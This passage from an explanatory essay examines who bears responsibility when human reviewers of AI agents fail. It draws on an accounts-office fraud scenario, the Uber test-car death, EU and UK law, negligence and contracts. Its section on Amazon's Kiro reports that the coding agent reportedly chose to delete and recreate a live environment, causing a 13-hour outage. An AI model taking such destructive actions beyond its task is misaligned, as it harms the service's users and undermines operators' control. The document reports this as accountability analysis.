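### Testing what would have made a difference

The same method can show which changes would have prevented the loss. The company could vary the summary and the time separately and give each version to a different group of clerks. Suppose it got these results.

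| Clerks who approved the fraudulent payment | Four minutes per request | Sixteen minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Rewritten summary | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

More time alone would achieve little, because clerks who see the original summary have no reason to phone. A better summary alone would help some of them, but most would still approve the payment because they would have no time to act on it. With both changes, nearly all would stop the payment. An investigator calculating causal shares could use these results instead of assuming what the clerk would have done. Here, the results would disprove the assumption that any clerk who saw the new details would have refused.

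Few offices have forty clerks available for a test, but a smaller office could spread disguised versions of the request over several months, with each clerk seeing a few of them. Other questions can be answered without clerks. For example, the developer can send the fraudster's email to a copy of the agent a hundred times and count how often it changes the bank details.

### Assigning the corrections

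Each correction needs an owner, a deadline and a test. The developer might have until the end of the month to stop the agent from accepting bank details by email, and the manager might have a week to give clerks time for calls. Reminding clerks to be careful is usually a poor correction because it has no test and requires nothing of the manager, which also makes it tempting. If the office does retrain its clerks, it should run the same disguised request again afterwards to see whether more of them stop it.

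Discipline should be separate from the inquiry. People who expect to lose their jobs over their answers will say less, and investigators will learn less. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, keeps the two separate. It does not assign fault or legal liability, and US law bars parties from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A company cannot give its own inquiry the same legal protection, but it can keep the people who run the inquiry out of any decision about dismissal.

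### Planted test cases

The company can test whether its reviewers catch fraud before a loss occurs by planting harmless fake payments in the queue. Each fake payment should go to an account the company owns, and after the clerk answers, the system should cancel the payment and tell the clerk it was a test.

The more tests the company runs, the more precisely it can estimate the catch rate. If clerks catch 14 of 20 fakes, the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they catch 140 of 200, that range narrows to about 63% to 76%. Even if clerks catch all of 30 fakes, they could still be missing nearly one fraud in ten.

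Too many tests would distort the result. If one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent and each clerk sees one fake among 120 requests a day, fakes are about eighty times as common as real frauds, which will probably make clerks more alert than usual. One fake per clerk per week would distort the result less but take longer to produce a reliable figure.

Tests at different points can show where a fraud would get through. A fake email requesting new bank details tests the agent, while a false account number already in the supplier's record tests the summary and the clerk. Comparing quiet mornings with busy afternoons tests the effect of the quota. If the same clerks, using the same screen, catch 80% of fakes in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, the workload is the likely cause.

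The results also affect who is responsible later. A manager who has seen the 30% figure and keeps the quota knows that the review step is failing, and can no longer claim to have relied on it in good faith. The company should therefore decide in advance what catch rate it will accept and who must act if the rate falls below it. After a real loss, investigators can use the earlier results as a form of substitution test that isn't biased by knowledge of the fraud.

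### Kiro and the AWS disruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a disruption in December 2025 that affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited four unnamed people and said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

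Amazon responded that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the disruption was brief and affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The Financial Times attributed a second incident to AWS, but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

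Both explanations of the December disruption could be true. The access controls may have allowed the deletion, and Kiro may have chosen it. Amazon's term "user error" also does not identify the user. It could be the engineer who assigned Kiro the task, the person who gave the role too much access, or whoever decided that such changes did not need a second person's review. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS did not require a colleague to review their changes. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

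Amazon could test its claim that the tool made no difference by giving other engineers the same task and permissions on a copy of the system and counting how many delete the environment. It could then run Kiro on the same copy many times. If Kiro deletes the environment much more often than the engineers do, the choice of tool mattered. If narrower permissions prevent the deletion in every case, the access controls mattered too. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report, so outsiders cannot check any of this. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has an interest in the answer.

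Amazon responded by requiring peer review before anyone can change live systems. This correction to its process suggests that the failure involved more than one user's mistake. The review also creates a new handoff. If reviewers lack the time or information to understand an agent's changes, the next failure may be blamed on them as "user error".

A later dispute shows why an inquiry should keep its drafts. In March 2026, Amazon discussed several outages of its retail website at an internal meeting. A document for the meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but someone deleted the reference beforehand, according to a CNBC report cited by Fortune (2026). The deletion may have been a fair correction, since Amazon says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. By Amazon's own account, an engineer in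 that one outage followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, yet Amazon again called this a user error and the cause "unrelated to AI". If the document's history showed who had removed the reference and why, readers could judge whether the change was fair.

### The Uber test car

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 left a much fuller record. It includes video of the driver, data from the car and the driver's phone records, all of which investigators used in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

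| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The driver looks down towards the phone |
| 5.6 seconds | The car's system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would now have the pedestrian in view |
| 1.2 seconds | The system recognises an emergency and, by design, holds back from braking for one second |
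| About 1 second | The driver looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | The driver starts to steer away |

The record contains strong evidence against the driver. The driver told investigators that they had been using the car's tablet, which was part of the job, but the tablet's data showed no activity at that time. The driver's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and the driver had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

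The record also counts against Uber. The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with its braking on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, but an independent track test with a dummy also found that the standard car would stop in time or slow down significantly.

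About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one so it could run more cars. The remaining person had to watch the road and enter notes on the tablet. Uber's testing division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

Uber's driver-facing cameras provided strong evidence against the driver after the death, but Uber had rarely watched the recordings and so made little use of them to prevent it. In the year before the crash, it still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and Uber had given the driver a performance award a few months before the crash.

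Uber could easily have run a substitution test on the stored video by taking a random sample of trips on the same route and counting how often other drivers looked away for more than a few seconds. The 18 cases show that the problem was not unique, but they don't show how common it was, because supervisors usually checked only after someone had reported a driver. The NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that seldom fails, so many drivers might have glanced away. Streaming a show for an entire trip would still be hard to excuse, even if others had done it.

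Prosecutors and accident investigators used these facts differently. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 and pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, as Shepardson (2023) reported in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*. The driver was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that the court could reduce the conviction from a felony to a misdemeanour if the driver completes probation, and that Uber quickly settled with the pedestrian's family.

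The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB still put the driver, the last human involved, first, even though its evidence suggests that either an attentive driver or the Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented the death.

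The recommendations are a better guide to what the investigators wanted to change. All six went to organisations: the federal road safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor vehicle officials, and Uber. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second person back in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It had also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Earlier on the night of the crash, the driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and such a system would probably have reacted.

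## Assigning duties before anything goes wrong

Uber put a second person back in its test cars only after one of the cars had killed a pedestrian. A deployer can make such decisions before it switches on an agent. It can write down who sets the threshold, the workload, the screen and the software version, and what each of them must do. If a payment then goes wrong, the company will already know whom to question besides the clerk.

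### A table of duties for the accounts office

Each duty needs a person's name beside it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows that the clerk reports to the manager, but not who may change the quota. The accounts office could use a table like this one.

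| What someone must own | Named owner | Duty before the agent starts | What obliges the owner to act again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to bank details | Head of IT | Have the developer block every change until a clerk records a phone call | A change goes through without a call |
| Threshold | Accounts manager | Escalate by risk as well as amount, and write down why | A fraud turns up among payments nobody reviewed |
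| Workload | Accounts manager, with a staffing budget from the finance director | Cap each clerk's requests at what the day allows | The queue passes the cap |
| Display | Developer's product manager | Show the old and new accounts, and list what nobody has checked | Clerks miss more planted fakes than the company accepts |
| Model version | Head of IT | Test each new version before using it, and keep the old one | The developer announces an update |
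| Payments without review | Finance director | Limit losses and payments to new accounts | Losses reach the limit |
| Log | Internal auditor | Check that the log saves the screen, the queue and the rules in force | An entry lacks one of them |
| A single request | Clerk | Phone the supplier when the request calls for it, or hold the payment and report that there is no time | The supplier does not confirm the account |

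The manager can check the workload entry with arithmetic. An eight-hour day has 480 minutes. Six calls about changed accounts take 72 minutes, which leaves 408, enough for 102 approvals at four minutes each. The quota is 120, so a manager who signs for the workload has to lower the quota, find 72 minutes of somebody else's time, or let more payments go out without approval.

Someone should be responsible for the model version because an agent's behavior can change even when no one in the office has changed anything. If the developer replaces the language model behind the agent, the new one may write different summaries or accept emails that the old one rejected, and last month's test results no longer apply. The head of IT can have clerks work through the same planted fakes with the new version before it handles real money.

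A badly drawn table could move the crumple zone from the clerk to the manager. Suppose the manager signs for the workload and asks for a second clerk, but the finance director refuses to pay for one. The manager now has a duty without the authority to carry it out, much as the clerk had a refuse button without the time to use it. An owner who is refused the money or permission to do the job should be able to hand the duty, in writing, to whoever refused.

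### Owning a batch when nobody can check each payment

When there are too many decisions for anyone to check individually, one person has to answer for the whole batch. For the invoices below £10,000, that could be the finance director, who would answer for the choice of checks, the limit on losses and the decision to keep the process running, but not for missing a particular bad invoice.

The checks have to suit the kind of error they are meant to catch. Suppose the agent pays 3,000 small invoices a month and an auditor examines a random 100. If all 100 are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, or 90 bad payments a month. A single fraud among the 3,000 has only a 1-in-30 chance of being in the sample. Random samples will reveal a common mistake, such as paying invoices twice, but for rare frauds the director would do better to have someone check every payment to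 an account that changed recently.

A batch owner also needs the power to stop the batch. If nobody senior enough will take responsibility for the unreviewed payments on those terms, the company has a good reason not to automate them.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

The EU AI Act assigns some of these duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and most of the relevant rules do not apply yet.

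The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them or alongside them.

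These articles come close to requiring both authority and capacity, but they do not mention time. A regulator might read "support" to include time, but Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a quota that allows four minutes for a twelve-minute check is not clearly unlawful.

The logging rule has a similar gap. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), high-risk systems must record events automatically, but it lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for other work shared between people and AI, logging inputs, outputs and times is not enough to comply, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor delegation. Courts and regulators have yet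 to settle whether Article 12 requires more than that.

All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

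Developers and deployers must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use their systems, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Training clerks on how the agent fails would help meet this duty.

Even in the EU, the high-risk rules probably would not cover the accounts agent. The list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as National Law Review notes, but not paying suppliers. The employment category does cover AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so if a company used AI to score its clerks from the office's log, the rules could apply to the scoring system but not to the agent that pays suppliers. The Act also lets member states and collective agreements give workers more protection, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus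 on AI* (2026) shows, so a union could negotiate limits on how managers use the log.

### When a score counts as the decision

A company whose software shapes a decision may say that someone else made the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA took this position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the agency had assessed her, it disclosed her score and a rough account of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

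Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the lender's decision and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

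The court closed this gap. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes its finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Producing the score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that both the credit agency and the lender must then comply with Article 22.

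Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided this result with a system that consulted a person repeatedly while working out the answer, since that could have broken the habit of following the score. This would help only if the people consulted had time to think about each question.

The reasoning fits the clerk's case very well, since an approval that almost always follows the agent's summary adds little to it. But the ruling is about personal data, so it would not cover a payment to a corporate supplier, and it does not decide who bears a loss. The court also set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

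Article 22 could still change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, says that an early draft by the member states dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The member states agreed on their final position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

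### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now "based solely on automated processing" if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

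The Act does not define "meaningful" further. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and that token review does not count. A clerk with a refuse button and four minutes to decide has the authority, but the approval would be hard to call meaningful if tests by the clerk's own office showed that clerks never had time to check.

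The Act also gives companies less reason to employ a token reviewer. The old rule prohibited most significant decisions made solely by software, so a company could gain a lot by adding a person to the process, however little that person did. A UK company may now automate many such decisions openly, with tighter limits where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A person may therefore look at the case only after the harm, when somebody complains.

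### Product liability and the autonomy defence

The new EU Product Liability Directive would help some injured people claim compensation from the developer. It counts software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

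The directive addresses the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside an opaque system. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes it as requiring courts to presume that an AI caused the harm when technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove. But the claimant must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the developer can rebut the presumption.

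A reviewer's mistake also gives the developer less protection under the directive. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the developer still owes the injured person the full amount, though national law may let the developer recover part of it from the third party. A patient hurt by a defective diagnostic tool could therefore claim compensation from its maker without proving that the doctor was at fault.

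The accounts office would gain nothing from the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, or damage to property or data not used purely for professional purposes, so a company could not claim for its lost £48,000. The directive also leaves English law unchanged, so the 1987 statute that makes software claims so difficult still applies. The EU had planned a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but has withdrawn it.

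In California, by contrast, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI has been barred since 1 January 2026, under a law known as AB 316, from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a developer can still blame the clerk.

### Negligence and the price of a phone call

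Where no special rule applies, an injured party usually has to prove negligence. American courts often describe the test with a formula named after the judge Learned Hand. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a call to the supplier costs £6 of a clerk's time. With the earlier fraud rate of one in twenty for emailed account changes, P × L for the £48,000 payment is £2,400, so failing to make the call is negligent. With only the vague summary and an apparent risk of one in 10,000, P × L is £4.80 and the call is not worth making.

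The two results show how much depends on whose knowledge and whose burden the court examines. The developer knew that the agent had taken the new details from an email. For the clerk, making a call also meant falling three approvals behind the quota. The manager created that extra burden and should not be able to rely on it to explain why nobody phoned.

Htin thinks the formula breaks down for many AI systems because the burden is undefined. If a hospital buys a tool to find patterns that doctors cannot see, a doctor can hardly be expected to verify those patterns by looking harder. Htin would replace the vague duty to be vigilant with three sets of duties that a court can check. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do and train staff on how the AI fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. Both would have to monitor the system after release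 and report failures.

Under this proposal, a court would presume a developer negligent after an unexplained harm unless the developer could prove that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Texas already protects companies that comply with that framework. The proposal gives developers a clear target, but a company could complete all the paperwork and still ship a summary that hides a changed bank account. Results from tests with real reviewers would be better evidence of care than the documents alone.

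### Doctors as intermediaries

Under the learned-intermediary doctrine in American law, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is expected to weigh the risks and advise the patient. If the warning was adequate and the doctor ignored it, the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the maker will usually fail, but the patient can still sue the doctor.

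Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a developer of diagnostic AI could argue that it has met its duty to warn by telling doctors how often the tool errs. This argument is weaker for AI than for drugs. If a drug causes bleeding in 1% of patients, a doctor can ask about a patient's history and choose a different drug. But a doctor who knows that an AI misses 1% of brain bleeds can only find the missed ones by reading every scan as if the AI were absent. The doctrine also covers only warnings, so it does not excuse a defective design, and US courts have had few chances to apply it to AI.

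In American regulation, independent review also helps determine whether decision-support software is regulated as a medical device. Software is exempt if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed one point when it revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

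Under the guidance, the exemption depends on what the developer intends and what the software shows. This improves the display, since a developer seeking the exemption has to explain the data and logic behind a recommendation. But the hospital decides how long the doctor has to read the explanation. A developer could qualify because a doctor can review the software's reasoning, even if the hospital gives its doctors so many patients that none of them review it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, so a tool that looks for bleeding on brain scans remains a regulated device.

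Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a scenario in which a clinic buys an AI that outperforms its doctors. The clinic reduces the doctors to checking the AI's output and, because checking is quicker, gives each of them more patients. They have so little time that they accept almost all of the output. When a patient is harmed, a court may divide the liability between several parties, but the doctor's share can still be out of proportion to their part in the decision. A table of duties for this clinic would list whoever raised the caseload as responsible for it.

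### Whether a doctor must follow a better machine

To decide whether a doctor who ignored an accurate AI was negligent, English courts would ask whether the doctor followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, a test from the 1957 case *Bolam*. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, courts have also required that practice to have a logical basis. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that, under these tests, doctors have no duty to use or follow an AI merely because it performs better on average.

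Berz sets two further conditions. The hospital or another institution must have endorsed the tool, and the doctor must have enough information to use it sensibly. Some of that information has to be available before adoption, which Berz calls pre-deployment transparency. The rest has to come with each result, so the doctor can interpret it for the particular patient. Average accuracy can hide serious errors for minority groups, and a doctor who knows only the average cannot tell whether the patient belongs to one of the affected groups.

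This would move part of the work of justifying a decision from the doctor to those who designed, approved and endorsed the tool. Berz also argues that a court may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information under its control. A hospital that kept no copy of what the AI displayed could not then benefit from doubt about what the doctor saw.

However, a hospital's endorsement of an AI may make it riskier for doctors to disagree with the tool. Berz notes that English judges increasingly treat clinical guidelines as evidence of good practice, and that a doctor who departs from an established protocol without explanation may be found negligent. Doctors may feel the same pressure to follow an AI their hospital has endorsed. The hospital should therefore state in its endorsement when it expects doctors to overrule the tool, and should accept a short written reason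 as enough.

### Whether the law should rely on reviewers at all

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green disputes the premise of rules like these. He compared 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms with research on what people can do. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

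Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. A private accounts office does not need public approval to pay its suppliers, but its finance director could ask for the same evidence. If clerks catch only three in ten planted frauds before launch, the director should not count their approval as a safeguard.

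Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue for using people more selectively in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person to a system does not automatically combine the strengths of both, and can create new errors. But people can do several useful jobs, and lawmakers often fail to say which one they want. A person may be there to correct mistakes, to keep things running in an emergency, to slow the process down, to justify the result, to treat someone with dignity, or to bear responsibility. Each job needs different conditions. For example, a person needs time and independent information to correct mistakes, but not just to bear responsibility.

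The accounts office has never decided which of these jobs the clerk is doing. The company would probably say the clerk corrects mistakes, but the quota and the screen suit someone who is there to bear responsibility. If the job is to correct mistakes, the rest of the office should be arranged around the phone call. If the job is to slow the process down, the company could replace the clerk with a 24-hour delay on payments to new accounts.

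Green disagrees with Crootof and her co-authors more about where to begin than about the clerk. Green asks for proof that a reviewer will be effective before anyone relies on one, but a company cannot collect that proof until it knows what the reviewer is supposed to do.

### Making the enterprise pay

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), David Vladeck proposed that when a self-driving car causes an unexplained crash, the companies that built it should be held jointly liable as a common enterprise. The victim would not have to prove which company was at fault, and the companies could divide the cost among themselves.

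Ordinary employer liability protects the reviewer less than it seems to. The employer normally pays, as hospitals do for their doctors, but the plaintiff must first prove that the reviewer was at fault. If the employer is liable regardless of fault, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove this, which removes one reason for anyone to accuse the reviewer.

Htin prefers a negligence standard because strict liability would make developers pay for remote risks they could not foresee, could discourage innovation, especially open-source work, and fits poorly with systems that change after sale. These concerns are real for a developer whose software thousands of strangers put to unexpected uses, but they are weaker reasons against making a deployer pay for harm caused by an agent it chose, configured and profits from.

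Chiodo and colleagues find a third model in English cases about mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos. Workers who had been exposed by several employers could not prove whose fibres had caused the disease, and in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay only in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could draw on these cases when a person and a machine work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. Parliament reversed the proportional rule for mesothelioma within months, because victims lost part of their compensation when a former employer had gone out of business. A patient would face the same problem if an insolvent AI company owed half the damages.

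A company can also protect its reviewers without waiting for new law by promising to indemnify them. It would pay their legal costs and any damages, and agree not to sue them itself, unless they had acted dishonestly or recklessly. California already requires employers to reimburse staff for losses that result directly from doing their jobs. But an indemnity would not have saved Patricia Reilly from dismissal or from four years without an income, so the clerk also needs a disciplinary rule. For instance, the company could agree not to punish anyone for an approval until it has run the substitution test.

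### Whether protected reviewers become careless

Managers may worry that a clerk with nothing to lose will stop checking, and some research on automation supports them. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students run a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions.

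Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier experiment by the same group. Telling them they would have to justify their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Pilots have strong professional norms and their own lives at stake, so an extra warning may have added little.

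Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think more carefully if they learn beforehand that they will have to explain their decision process to a well-informed listener whose views they do not know. People who are accountable only for the outcome, or to someone whose preferences are obvious, tend to think defensively or conform. If clerks expect to be asked why a payment went wrong, they will want someone to share the blame. Expecting to be asked how they confirmed the account gives them a reason to confirm it.

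Researchers have studied how liability affects care in medicine. Active-duty members of the US armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while their families could. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that doctors' immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. But Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found that patient safety gradually declined in five states that had capped malpractice damages. Reducing legal pressure does not reliably make professionals careless, but it can weaken care, perhaps because both hospitals and doctors have less reason to invest in safety.

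None of these studies tested a reviewer of AI agents, and a clerk doesn't have the training of a pilot or a doctor. Still, the studies suggest that the company should keep the clerk accountable for the process. The protection should cover what the clerk could not have known or had no time to check. A clerk who had the warning, the instruction and the time to phone would still be fully accountable for not phoning.

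The worry about carelessness also applies to everyone else in the table. A manager who can pass the cost of a fraud to a clerk has less reason to pay for a second clerk. A developer whose customers promise to check everything has less reason to improve the summary. One decision by the manager or the developer can prevent thousands of bad payments, so their carelessness would cost more than the clerk's.

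### What contracts can and cannot shift

In practice, contracts assign many of these duties. Some coding tool providers, for example, use them to leave all checking to the customer. Contracts can determine which company pays, but they have less effect on what anyone owes to outsiders or regulators.

| Contract | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and deployer | Make one pay the other's losses, cap the amount, or assign tasks such as testing | Take away an injured outsider's right to sue, or cancel a duty the law places on either company |
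| Deployer and outsourcing agency | Make the agency supply and train the reviewers | Excuse the deployer for a quota it sets itself |
| Employer and reviewer | Define the checks, and promise to indemnify the reviewer | Make an unworkable task reasonable |

In the EU, a developer cannot use a contract to avoid liability to injured people under the Product Liability Directive. In England, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and a court can strike out many other exclusions if they are unreasonable. Two businesses have more freedom to decide who bears a purely financial loss. A court might uphold a £100 cap on the developer's liability if the accounts office had a real chance to negotiate, and the office would then bear nearly all of the £48,000 loss.

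Some duties under the AI Act can also shift without either company intending it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* explains that a deployer can take on a developer's duties if it meets certain criteria, such as making a substantial change to a high-risk system. Before rebuilding the approval screen of such a system, a company should check whether doing so would make it responsible for the whole design.

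Reviewers have the least bargaining power and often do not see the contract between the companies. English law can also let an employer recover a loss from a careless employee. In 1957 the House of Lords held a lorry driver liable for damages his employer had paid after he injured a colleague at work. Insurers later agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully, but that agreement does not bind an employer who sues, as Peebles Media did in Scotland.

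The accounts office can use its contract with the developer to cover what its own staff cannot do. The developer could promise 30 days' notice of any new model, the option to stay on the old version until tests are complete, a saved copy of every screen, and a deadline for fixing reported faults. It could also agree to share losses caused by a fault it already knew about and had not fixed. The clerk's contract can be much shorter. It should list the checks the clerk must make and the time allowed for them, and state that a clerk who runs out of time may hold a payment without penalty.
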